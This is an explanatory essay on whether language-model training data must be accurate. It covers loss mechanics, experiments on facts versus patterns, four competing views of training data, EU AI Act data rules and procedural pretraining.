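# Does Training Data Need to Be Factually Accurate? Learning Patterns and Learning Facts from Text

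## What a training text can teach: facts, patterns and procedures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. To train the model, developers run text through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, tone, arithmetic and the date of the French Revolution this way, from the same text, and nobody labels which of these are facts, patterns or procedures.

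A lot of training text is false. Web pages contain mistakes, novels describe things that never happened, old encyclopedias list countries that no longer exist, and people post worked solutions with errors. How much this matters depends on what the model learns from the text. A page with a wrong date is still an example of English, and possibly of correct arithmetic.

### How training works

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the longest. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was high, and large if it was one in a thousand. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have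 lowered the loss. Pretraining uses far more text than people can fact-check. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists roughly 15 trillion tokens for Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, in versions with about eight billion weights each.

Developers change the data mixture during training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers released all of its training data, describes a main mixture from crawled sources, a higher-quality "midtraining" mixture meant to begin developing the model's reasoning, and a large collection of scientific PDFs for teaching it to handle long documents.

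Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions with example answers. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the next-token loss but computes it only on the answer, as *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes. An error in an example answer therefore changes the weights through the same calculation as an error on a web page.

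In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a question instead of learning from supplied ones. A rule scores the answers, and training makes the tokens of the better-scoring ones more probable and those of the worse-scoring ones less so. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a key or by running the code. The question and its key then have to be accurate, but the reasoning trace, meaning the steps written before the final answer, can contain anything as long as that answer matches the key.

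### One passage, three kinds of content

Here is a passage of the sort a quiz site might carry:

> How much older is the Eiffel Tower than the Golden Gate Bridge? The tower opened in 1889 and the bridge in 1937. 1937 − 1889 = 48, so the tower is 48 years older.

The opening dates are factual content. They concern particular things in the world, and a reader who does not already know them cannot work them out from the rest of the passage. The pattern is what would stay the same across thousands of other passages, such as an answer following a question and reusing its nouns, or a year following "opened in". The procedure is subtracting one date from the other. It works on any pair of years, including invented ones, and given both dates, a model that can subtract does not need to have seen the answer "48" before.

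These categories overlap in some cases. "Seven times eight is fifty-six" is the output of a procedure, but most people, and probably most models, just store it. Even so, an edit to the passage can affect one category and leave the others intact. If 1889 is changed to 1899 and the difference to 38, the date is false, but the subtraction and the English are still correct. If the true dates stay and the difference is changed to 58, only the subtraction is wrong. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) takes this separation to an extreme by using simple algorithms to generate training sequences, which can exercise skills but cannot directly supply any facts.

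### What one false word does

Suppose a model is trained on the question "What is the capital of France?" followed by the answer "The capital of France is Berlin." Only the last word is wrong. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Loss (nats) | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
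| capital | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| France | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Berlin | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

A nat is the unit of loss that comes from using natural logarithms. The last column concerns the raw scores that the model computes for each token in its vocabulary before it produces probabilities. The training step pushes these scores up or down. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the size of each push as the gap between the probability that the model assigned to the token and "what actually happened", which counts as 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. For the token that came next, the gap is 1 − p. Here, "what actually happened" is that the text contained "Berlin", and the formula includes nothing about France.

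"Berlin" accounts for about 96 per cent of the loss on this sentence. The model predicted the surrounding words well, so they push it very little. Nothing in the step pushes against the grammar, since even the false word is a city name where a city name belongs. If the sentence had ended in "Paris", at a probability of, say, 0.95, the loss and the push would each have been 0.05. The true sentence would therefore have changed the model very little, with a push one-twentieth as strong as that of the false one.

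Probabilities must add up to one, so when the probability of "Berlin" rises, the probability of some other token has to fall. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that, in general, raising the probability of the observed token lowers that of its competitors. By the textbook formula, each competitor's score drops in proportion to the probability it already had, so "Paris" accounts for nearly all of the decrease and the score for "banana" barely changes.

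Discounting surprising words in training would weaken the influence of some true statements as well as errors. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, a low probability can mean that the target is wrong or that the model has not yet learned something true, and the standard loss treats both alike. A model that gives 0.001 to "Ngerulmud" after "The capital of Palau is" receives the same push of 0.999 as it does from "Berlin", though this time the push is right. One of the alternative losses they analyse multiplies the push by p, which would shrink it about a thousandfold in both cases. Their own proposal varies the discount with how concentrated the model's prediction is. They reason that a target is more likely to be wrong when it contradicts a confident prediction than when it contradicts an unsure one. That seems sensible for capitals of large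 countries, though it would also protect mistakes the model is confident about.

Changing a score in a single training step is far from enough to create a settled belief, and how often a false fact must appear before a model retains it is a separate question. But the probability figure does predict how much a new text will affect the model's output in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, had a model generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords and ranging from plain truths through factual falsehoods to scrambled words. They inserted the texts one at a time into otherwise ordinary training and measured how much more likely the keyword became in unrelated sentences. After training on a text that linked joy to the colour vermilion, the model gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted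 water.

The best predictor of this spillover was the keyword's probability before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread to unrelated sentences, while those above it spread very little. This relationship held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. Three presentations of a text, spaced twenty training steps apart, were enough to cause spillover. Rewriting the text so that intermediate phrases led up to the surprising word cut the spillover by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. This is decent evidence that the surprise itself causes the spillover, though Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. The finding complicates the Berlin example, because a model can still learn grammar from the sentence but may also repeat the false word in unrelated contexts. Since the spillover depended on improbability, a true but surprising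 text could cause it too.

### A miniature language with facts in it

Real text mixes facts and patterns so thoroughly that researchers cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, therefore built an artificial language in which they could. Its factual stream consists of 100 source-target pairs, which are arbitrary pairings of tokens that stand in for facts such as France–Paris. Its statistical stream comes from ten templates. Each template generates filler from three background tokens using a Markov chain (a rule in which the chance of each token depends on the one before it) and reserves an early slot for the source and a later one for the target. A training sequence is 50 tokens of filler from one template with one pair inserted into the slots. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns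 from these sequences by ordinary next-token prediction, with no markers to show which tokens are facts.

To test it, the researchers give the model the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and let it write the rest. They score the result three ways:

- Factual recall asks whether the only fact token in the completion is the right target.
- Position accuracy asks whether a fact token of any kind appears in the reserved slot, with filler everywhere else.
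- Statistical loss measures how far the model's predictions for the filler depart from the template's true probabilities.

Translated back into English, "The capital of France is Berlin" would pass on position and style and fail on recall.

The scores improve at different speeds. The model learns where a fact goes before it learns which fact goes there, as if it learned that a city name follows "The capital of France is" before learning which city. But learning the facts and learning the background statistics also slow each other down. A larger background vocabulary, or a chain that looks further back, slowed the learning of facts. Going from 10 facts to 100 slowed the learning of the background statistics, though less. Memorising facts can therefore limit how much grammar a model learns within a fixed training budget.

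The other main variable was variety, the share of the ten templates in which each fact appeared during training. The researchers varied this while keeping each fact's number of appearances roughly constant. When a fact appeared in only one or two templates, the model recalled it almost perfectly in those and badly in the rest, so it had in effect learned particular sentences rather than the fact. The exception was a version in which every template had its slots in the same place, which seems to have given the model enough of a cue to recall facts adequately in the other templates. Too little variety could also hurt style. When the templates differed in their statistics, long training on low-variety data made the model's filler worse in combinations of fact and template it had not seen.

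Models trained on high-variety text learn more slowly at first. After 3,000 steps a middling level of variety gave the best recall, but by 16,000 steps the high-variety models had overtaken the low-variety ones. A ten-layer model learned faster than the four-layer one but still failed to recall facts at the lowest variety. A solution that generalises exists at every level of variety, but training at the lowest level did not reach it. When Behnia and colleagues transplanted either the attention patterns or the input embeddings from a high-variety model, position and style recovered even on low-variety data, but recall recovered only when they also transplanted the output layer.

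The experiment cannot show whether false training data does any harm. Its pairs are random, and a pair is correct only because the training data contains it. If France–Berlin replaced France–Paris, every curve would presumably look the same. The experiment also includes no contradictory versions of a fact and no procedures.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derive a similar division from theory. They model text as generated from a grammar of fixed size and a stock of knowledge that grows with the amount of text, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare. Under their assumptions, the avoidable part of the loss after N sentences is at most about A/N^(1−α) + B/N, up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from knowledge and the second from grammar, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how quickly new facts appear. If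 α were 0.5, a hundred times more text would cut the grammar term a hundredfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. The model learns facts roughly in order of frequency, and a model that is too small never learns the rare ones. If that picture is right, false statements affect the slower-shrinking knowledge term, where each fact depends on its own few appearances, while nearly every sentence, true or false, helps the model learn grammar.

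The finding about variety has some support in real English. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events, written as news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, social media feeds and corporate documents. They mixed these into further training at 5 per cent of the samples. They distinguish three kinds of memorisation: verbatim, where the model reproduces the exact words; factual, where it can answer a question it never saw; and stylistic, where it picks up only the style. Structured outlines that listed the facts improved the answers least. The varied documents did better, although the researchers caution that some of the gain may come from general familiarity with the fictional data rather than from the individual facts.

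### Ways for a text to be wrong

"Inaccurate" covers several different defects, and there is no reason to expect a model to react to them all in the same way.

A false assertion presents something untrue as true, such as "the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." Fiction also contains untrue sentences, but it usually has signs of what kind of text it is, such as chapter headings and dialogue. Readers can use these signs, and in principle a model can too. The documents in FictionalQA are harder to classify because they remove the signs. When an invented event is written up as a news report, nothing in the text distinguishes it from real news. An outdated claim was true when someone wrote it. "The Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in the world" was true until 1930, but the sentence has no date to show when it applied.

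The remaining defects concern reasoning. An invalid step does not follow from what came before, such as 1937 − 1889 = 58. A wrong final answer may come from an invalid step, from valid reasoning based on a false premise, or from a slip at the end, such as working out 48 and then writing 84.

An invalid step can also lead to a right answer, which is important for reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trying to find a counterfeit coin in as few weighings as possible. There are four coins, meant to weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, and the counterfeit is slightly off its weight. The model starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides are unequal whichever coin is fake, so the deductions that follow are unfounded. The model still concludes correctly that two weighings are enough, and a checker that looks only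 at the final answer gives it full marks. In a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 26.28 per cent of the correct ones contained flawed reasoning. Another language model, Claude, judged the responses, so the figure is less precise than its decimals suggest, but the share is not negligible.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning", and report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. To address this, they trained a second model to grade the proof itself, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous argument, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

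### Truth and validity

Logicians distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. It gives an example of a valid argument in which every statement is false: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. *Deductions and Validity*, a logic textbook, gives an example of the reverse, an invalid argument in which every statement is true. It concludes "Paris is in France" from true premises that have nothing to do with Paris.

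A collection of golden-toaster arguments would be a good guide to syllogisms, even though it would be useless for learning about toasters. This is the basic reason for thinking that a model could learn procedures from untrue text. Fact-checking a corpus would remove these arguments but keep the Paris argument.

Whether models keep the two properties apart is another question. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge whether syllogisms were valid, using 1,280 of them that combined valid and invalid forms with conclusions true or false of the real world. These are the percentages of correct judgements from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, first when it answered straight away and then when it wrote out its reasoning:

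| Syllogism | Answering at once | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100 | 99 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68 | 87 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98 | 100 |

When an argument's logical form and the truth of its conclusion pointed to the same answer, the model was nearly perfect. When they pointed to different answers, its answer followed the truth of the conclusion in about a third of cases, a bias people also tend to show. Having the model write out its steps removed most of the bias, and almost all of it in the newer Qwen3-14B. The effect is well enough established that a competition for language researchers measures it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the scoring, which rewards correct judgments of validity and deducts points for any influence of plausibility.

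Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. They found one direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false", and the two were strongly aligned. Adding the truth direction to the activations changed a model's judgments of validity. They did not trace this back to training data, but ordinary text is a plausible cause, since good arguments and true conclusions usually appear together in it.

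## Four answers to the question

A false text can teach valid reasoning in principle, but in practice models don't seem to fully separate validity from truth, so logic alone does not settle how much false training data matters. Research supports at least four answers: the structure view, the accuracy view, the consistency view and the source view. Probably nobody holds any of them in a pure form. Most of the papers behind them make a narrower claim about one kind of training, and applying that claim to training data in general goes further than the papers do.

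### Structure matters and truth mostly does not

According to the structure view, a model is valuable mainly for its general skills, such as following an argument or noticing that an approach has failed. These skills work the same way on any content, so a model can practise subtraction on invented dates. Facts matter less because the model can look them up when needed. If all of this is right, any text that shows the skills will do, and it hardly matters whether its statements are true.

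Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, come close to this position with their subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" They damaged long mathematical reasoning traces in different ways, then fine-tuned a model on them to see which kinds of damage hurt its performance. They use "structure" to mean how the steps connect, for example trying an approach, checking it and backtracking, and "content" to mean what is inside a step, including its numbers, as well as the final answer.

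This distinction differs from the one between validity and truth. The step "1 + 1 = 3" is invalid, but Li and colleagues count it as bad content rather than bad structure, so they tolerate errors that a logician would not. Their claim also concerns a model that had already been pretrained and could presumably add, so it doesn't settle whether a model could learn addition from such traces. They trained their main model only on traces whose answers had passed a correctness check.

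*Procedural Pretraining* describes a short warm-up on material such as balanced brackets and sorted lists before ordinary pretraining begins. It argues that web text teaches knowledge and the skills for handling it at the same time, which leads models to rely on surface cues where they need a systematic method. Brackets have no subject matter, so they offer no such cues. But a string of brackets is not a false statement, and the paper presents the warm-up mainly as a complement to ordinary text, without claiming that the ordinary text can be false.

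The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, went further in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy says pretraining fills the model with knowledge and also builds small algorithms inside the network that let it solve problems. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he says, because models rely on it too much and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would aim for a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the problem-solving strategies but has little memory and looks facts up. He guesses that a billion weights might be enough for a good one. He compares it with people, whose poor memory for detail forces them to find general patterns.

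Karpathy also says that errors do not spoil the skills, a premise the structure view needs. Pretraining documents are full of "factual mistakes, errors, nonsensical things", but at scale "the noise washes away". He presents this as a puzzle and does not explain it. He still expects datasets to improve a great deal, and wants capable models to pick out the parts of the pretraining text that teach thinking. He would also keep some basic knowledge, since a model that has to look up everything cannot think in its head.

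Someone choosing data on the structure view would spend money on clear, varied and well-ordered demonstrations rather than on fact-checking. They would welcome fiction, outdated textbooks and invented problems. The premise about looking things up seems the weakest part of the argument. A model that searches for a fact may find two pages that disagree, and it needs some knowledge to judge between them. Karpathy's allowance for basic knowledge partly answers this objection, but then at least that knowledge has to be accurate.

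### Accuracy matters throughout

The accuracy view holds that a developer should try to get every fact in the training data right. The loss has no term for truth, so a model will repeat false statements it has read often enough. People ask the model questions whose answers they cannot check and base decisions on the replies, and nobody can tell in advance which fact a decision will depend on.

Medical researchers make this case most directly. "LLMs heavily rely on unverified training data," the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann told the New York hospital system NYU Langone, adding that this leaves the models vulnerable to inaccurate information. Oermann's team tested this concern by planting false medical statements in a training set (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*). In its summary of the study, the US Agency for Healthcare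 Research and Quality (2025) stated the accuracy view most flatly, writing that models "must be trained on accurate information" to produce safe and accurate output. That wording is the agency's own, and it is stronger than a poisoning experiment can support, because such an experiment can show that planted falsehoods do harm but not that every error does.

*Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that when models repeat a false claim, they often add causes and scientific-sounding language that make it more persuasive. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models in the study by Alber and colleagues did as well as before on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

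Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether false facts in training data affect decisions as well as answers. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used a fixed rule to turn the models' answers into choices. The false facts affected the choices, though much less often than they appeared in direct answers. Some wrong choices involved facts that the models still got right when asked directly. This supports the premise that falsehood in training data affects decisions, but it suggests that a developer cannot estimate the damage by asking the model about the fact. Tian and Rizoiu do not argue that all training data has to be accurate.

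The advice for someone choosing data is to remove false content and prefer verified sources. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for people who build medical fine-tuning sets, recommends removing every sample with harmful content and lists misinformation among its safety criteria. This is practical for a few thousand question-answer pairs but not for pretraining text. Dropping everything unverified from pretraining text would also remove most of its fiction, argument and casual conversation, along with the patterns a model could learn from them.

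*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is nearer to the structure view than to the accuracy view, because its argument is mostly about clear demonstrations. It describes a small programming model trained on "textbook quality" data, partly filtered from the web and partly written by another model. The phrase suggests accuracy, since publishers check textbooks for mistakes, but the qualities that Gunasekar and colleagues list are "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced". They complain that ordinary code from the web depends on other files, does nothing interesting, hides its logic in poorly documented functions and covers topics unevenly, but they don't complain that it is wrong. They even remark in their conclusion that the model-written data had a high error rate, and that it is interesting how well their model did anyway. They were not indifferent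 to errors, since they expected significant gains from using a better model to write the data.

### Accuracy as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the accuracy view. Article 10(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data for training, validating and testing a system to be relevant to its task, sufficiently representative of the cases it will meet, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of ...". An explanatory summary on the same page leaves out the qualifications about extent and purpose and describes the required data sets simply as "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

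The clause about purpose makes the accuracy requirement depend on how the system will be used. A developer of a system that ranks job applications has good reason to correct records of who was qualified, but much less reason to correct a wrong capital for Palau. Medically false letters could be appropriate training data for a system that reads nineteenth-century medical letters, provided that the transcriptions were right. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, extends the same standard to labels, the answers or categories that people attach to training examples. A false sentence correctly labeled "false" would presumably meet that standard.

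The duty covers only high-risk systems, and it does not yet apply. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed other parts of Article 10 but left paragraph 3 alone. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, a copy of the amended timetable at ai-act-law.eu, lists these dates for the sections that include Article 10. Under the earlier timetable, the whole Act would have applied by August 2027. Lawmakers attributed the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

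Many companies build on a general-purpose model that somebody else pretrained. Paragraph 3 does not address how far back the duty extends through that model's training text.

### Consistency matters

According to the consistency view, how much harm an error does depends on how it fits with other text and with what the model has already learned. The evidence for these two factors differs.

Suppose a thousand pages each contain one date subtraction, and half the answers are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the model can only memorise them separately, while the right answers still follow a single rule that works on every problem. If every wrong answer is one too large, the wrong answers also follow a rule. That rule is about as easy to learn as subtraction, and nothing in the text favours the correct one. The second set of pages would do more damage, even though both sets contain five hundred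 errors.

Scattered errors also have less influence because each wrong answer is rarer than the correct one. If five pages give 48 and five others each give a different wrong number, 48 is the most common answer. A model that merely copied frequencies would favour 48 without having learned anything about subtraction.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tried to measure a preference for correct answers with this second effect removed. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions, and concludes that the models failed to filter out consistent or learnable false structure, "not falsehood as such". This is close to the first half of the view, but there were exceptions. One systematic error did not behave like the others, and the smaller models showed no preference for correct answers even over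 random errors. The title refers to the idea that training favours whatever has the shortest description, but two experiments designed to confirm this mechanism failed to do so.

The other half is that text does harm when it contradicts what the model has already learned. This claim is inferred from several results, and no researcher states it directly. "Berlin" causes a large change only in a model that already expects "Paris", and an untrained network has nothing for the text to contradict. Sun and colleagues found that improbable words spill over into unrelated sentences, which suggests that such changes can spread. If a developer fine-tuned a model on many answers that contradicted what it had learned, the model might even learn to answer falsely in general, rather than learning only those answers. But the argument applies equally to true statements that a model rates as improbable, so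 correcting a model's mistakes could cause the same kind of damage.

A system of false claims with plenty of supporting detail prepares the reader for each surprising claim, and Sun and colleagues found that this sort of preparation reduces spillover. A model might therefore learn a coherent falsehood more thoroughly than an isolated one, but with less spillover.

A developer who accepted the consistency view would look for errors with a common origin, such as pages copied from one mistaken original or a thousand exercises from a program with a bug, and would ignore scattered ones. They would be especially suspicious of synthetic data. Karpathy told Patel that if you ask a model ten times to think about the same book chapter, you get ten similar results. His concern is the loss of variety, but a model that repeats itself probably repeats its mistakes too. Before fine-tuning, the developer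 would also compare the answers in the new data with the model's existing answers and look closely at the disagreements.

### Source matters

The source view is pieced together from scattered results. It starts from the fact that predicting a text well requires some idea of what kind of text it is. After "the dragon opened its mouth", flames are likely in a fantasy novel and unlikely in a guide to Indonesian reptiles. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up signs of genre and authorship, and what the model learns from a text can stay tied to those signs. When a user later asks a plain question, the wording of the question and the model's fine-tuning steer the model toward the kind of text in which people state facts carefully. On this view, a false sentence does harm only if the model cannot distinguish its source from a reliable one.

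In a survey of earlier work, Krestnikov mentions two relevant results. Joshi and colleagues (2024) link a model's truthfulness to the "personas" in its pretraining text, roughly the kinds of writer it learns to imitate. Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the structure slogan, found that models trained on conflicting statements tend to follow the more formal and polished text. The persona result is what one would expect from the source view. The formality result is less comforting, because it means that models use signs of a source that anyone can fake, and would treat a hoax written in the style of an encyclopedia as reliable.

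Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment also counts against the source view. They trained a model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which had misreported 183 people facing legal action as 183 arrested arsonists. When they asked the model for a public briefing, it often brought up arrests for arson. A briefing does not resemble a Facebook post, so the model was not limiting the claim to the kind of text it came from. A defender could fairly reply that nothing in a sincere post marks it as wrong, but would then be conceding that ordinary text often lacks the signs the view depends on.

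On this view, a developer should keep fiction, old books and even misinformation, with their titles, dates and authors attached, and add labels where the originals have none. The developer should avoid false text that looks like it comes from a reliable source, such as the invented news reports in FictionalQA. An encyclopedia from 1925 would be fine as long as its date was attached.

### Where the views predict different results

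The views are partly compatible. Someone could accept the structure view about reasoning and the accuracy view about drug doses. But they lead to different expectations on these points:

1. What a model learns from brackets, invented worlds, fiction and old books. On the structure view, it gains skills that carry over to ordinary tasks. On the accuracy view, it also takes the invented and outdated claims with it. On the source view, those claims stay behind if the text shows what it is.
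2. What happens when worked solutions contain errors. If the structure view is right, wrong numbers and answers cost little as long as the steps connect. If the accuracy view is right, the cost rises with the number of errors. The consistency view implies that a repeated mistake costs more than the same number of unrelated ones.
3. Whether facts and skills come from different documents and depend on different weights. The structure view needs a good deal of separation, or nobody could neglect the facts and keep the skills. The more the two overlap, the better the case for accuracy throughout.
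4. How often a false fact has to appear before a model learns it, and how far it then spreads. On the accuracy view, small doses are dangerous and reach decisions. On the structure view, a false fact is a single bad entry that the model can correct by looking it up.
5. Which errors cancel out. The amount of falsehood decides this on the accuracy view, and its pattern decides it on the consistency view.
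6. What unfamiliar facts do in fine-tuning. On the accuracy view, true ones should be safe. On the consistency view, even a true statement can do harm if the model finds it improbable enough. On the structure view, the model mostly takes in style and format, and the facts hardly register.
7. What a model learns from answers that it holds to be false. The accuracy view gives reason to expect those particular errors and whatever depends on them. The consistency view allows for false answers on unrelated subjects as well.
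8. What to do with doubtful text. The accuracy view favours deleting it, the structure view favours rewriting it more clearly, and the source view favours keeping it with a label.

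## Skills learned from abstract data, invented worlds, fiction and old books

The structure view predicts that a model can learn useful skills from text that contains no true statements about the world. Researchers have tested this with strings of symbols, puzzles about invented people, novels, and library books from before the First World War. The results get harder to interpret as the text gets more natural, because a novel differs from a newspaper in many ways besides being untrue.

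### Strings with no subject matter

Procedural data is text that a short program writes by following a fixed rule. One of the rules in *Procedural Pretraining* simulates a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates: new items go on top, and only the top item can come off. Here is a short example:

`1 2 3 P | 2 1`

Each number goes onto the pile, and P removes the top one. The numbers left on the pile appear after the bar, listed from the top down. In this case 1, 2 and 3 go on, P removes the 3, and 2 and 1 remain. The loss counts only the tokens after the bar, because the program chooses the operations before the bar at random. For actual training, the program uses 100 symbols and writes longer sequences, which mostly add items at first and mostly remove them towards the end. Other programs sort a list, delete its duplicates, merge two lists or write correctly nested brackets.

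A string is correct if it follows its own rule. The program produces only correct strings, so the data contains no errors, even though it doesn't describe anything.

The researchers first tried such data on tiny two-layer transformers. One task was to find the value that belonged to a given label in a list of 30 pairs. A model trained only on this task got 11 per cent right, while one that had first warmed up on nested brackets got 98 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the tokens inside each warm-up sequence, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order, accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

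A warm-up could also reduce accuracy. Stack data raised average accuracy on the list task to 55 per cent, with wide variation between runs, but cut sorting accuracy from 83 per cent to 21. The stack data contained no mistakes, so error-free training text can evidently still teach a habit that interferes with another task.

The next step was to warm up larger models and then train them on ordinary text. For models with about 124 million weights, 2.1 million procedural tokens were enough for a clear improvement on web pages, computer code and mathematics questions. That was between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the ordinary training text. The researchers also measured how much ordinary text a warmed-up model needed to reach the same loss as a model without the warm-up:

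| Model and ordinary text | Procedural tokens | Ordinary text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, web pages | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Small model, code | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Small model, mathematics | 10.4 million | 86% |
| 1.3 billion weights, web pages | 82 million | 66% |
| 1.3 billion weights, code | 82 million | 75% |

The larger models therefore also needed much less text, but with a warm-up closer to 1 per cent of the total. Adding more procedural data did not always help.

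The difference in the finished models is less impressive than these savings. With the full amount of web text, the warm-up lowered the largest model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 28.8 to 27.3. On two tests of everyday and school-level knowledge, warmed-up models gained less than one percentage point. The 1.3-billion-weight model was trained on only 6.6 billion tokens of web text, far fewer than current models are. A model with so little training has more to gain from a head start, and *Procedural Pretraining* leaves open how much of the advantage would remain at full scale.

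### What the warm-up changes inside the model

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the model can link a pronoun to a name in an earlier sentence. MLP layers process each position separately, and many researchers think they store much of the model's information about the world.

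To find which layers carried the benefit of the warm-up, the researchers kept the warmed-up weights in only one kind of layer and reset the rest to random values before ordinary training. Keeping the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping the MLP layers worked best for ordinary English, reducing the web text needed to 42 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when they kept all the warmed-up weights. Code with comments and mathematics questions in words did best when they kept both kinds of layer.

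The result for English is odd, because procedural data contains no facts for an MLP layer to store. The researchers had also discarded what the model had learned about individual symbols before training it on real words, so the benefit could not depend on what any particular symbol stood for. They tested some simple explanations on the small tasks. Shuffling the warmed-up weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but scrambles their arrangement, removed most of the gain. Forcing attention layers to focus sharply on a few tokens, as the warmed-up ones did, failed to reproduce it. So the arrangement of the weights matters, but nobody has yet worked out what it does.

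This suggests that MLP layers do something useful for language besides storing facts, which makes it harder to divide a network neatly into a part for knowledge and a part for skill. I would not conclude much about factual storage from this result.

### Why the rule and the timing matter

In September 2026 some of the same researchers published a follow-up on whether the benefit lasts, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026). They warmed up models of 135 and 360 million weights on stack data, which made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. They then gave the models ordinary pretraining on educational web pages and fine-tuned them on real multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born.

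They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The warm-up raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points out of 100 on the MuSiQue benchmark, and by less on two others. The larger model improved on two of the three. But the warm-up left the smaller model's loss on ordinary text about the same and made the larger model's slightly worse, so the loss alone would not have shown these gains.

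The model improved on questions in which each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two people was born first. This fits the stack rule, which requires the model to track a sequence of changes to get the final contents right.

Shinnick and colleagues then altered the rule. In one version they replaced the stack with a queue, where the oldest item leaves first. The program still gave correct answers, but the models did worse on the real questions than models with no warm-up. In another version they kept the stack but listed its final contents in random order. Most of those answers were in the wrong order by the original rule, yet the models kept most of the benefit. One possible reason is that the items left in a queue are always the most recent ones, so the model can count removals and ignore the rest of the history.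 With a stack, it has to work out which item each removal affected, even if it then lists the remaining items in the wrong order.

This only partly supports the structure view. A model can learn a skill from meaningless strings and use it on real questions, but the strings need a quite specific kind of structure. Two sets of strings can look almost identical and follow equally strict rules, yet only one of them helps.

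Timing mattered as well. The early warm-up still helped at every point the researchers checked during 2.7 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Inserting the same stack data partway through pretraining helped less, and adding it at the end did not improve the average score on the real questions. On an artificial test of following links from one item to the next, models given stack data at the end were less accurate on the longest chains than models that never saw it. So developers cannot assume that meaningless practice text can be added at any stage without harm. All of this evidence comes from small models and one family of rules, and largely from one group of researchers.

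### Questions about people who do not exist

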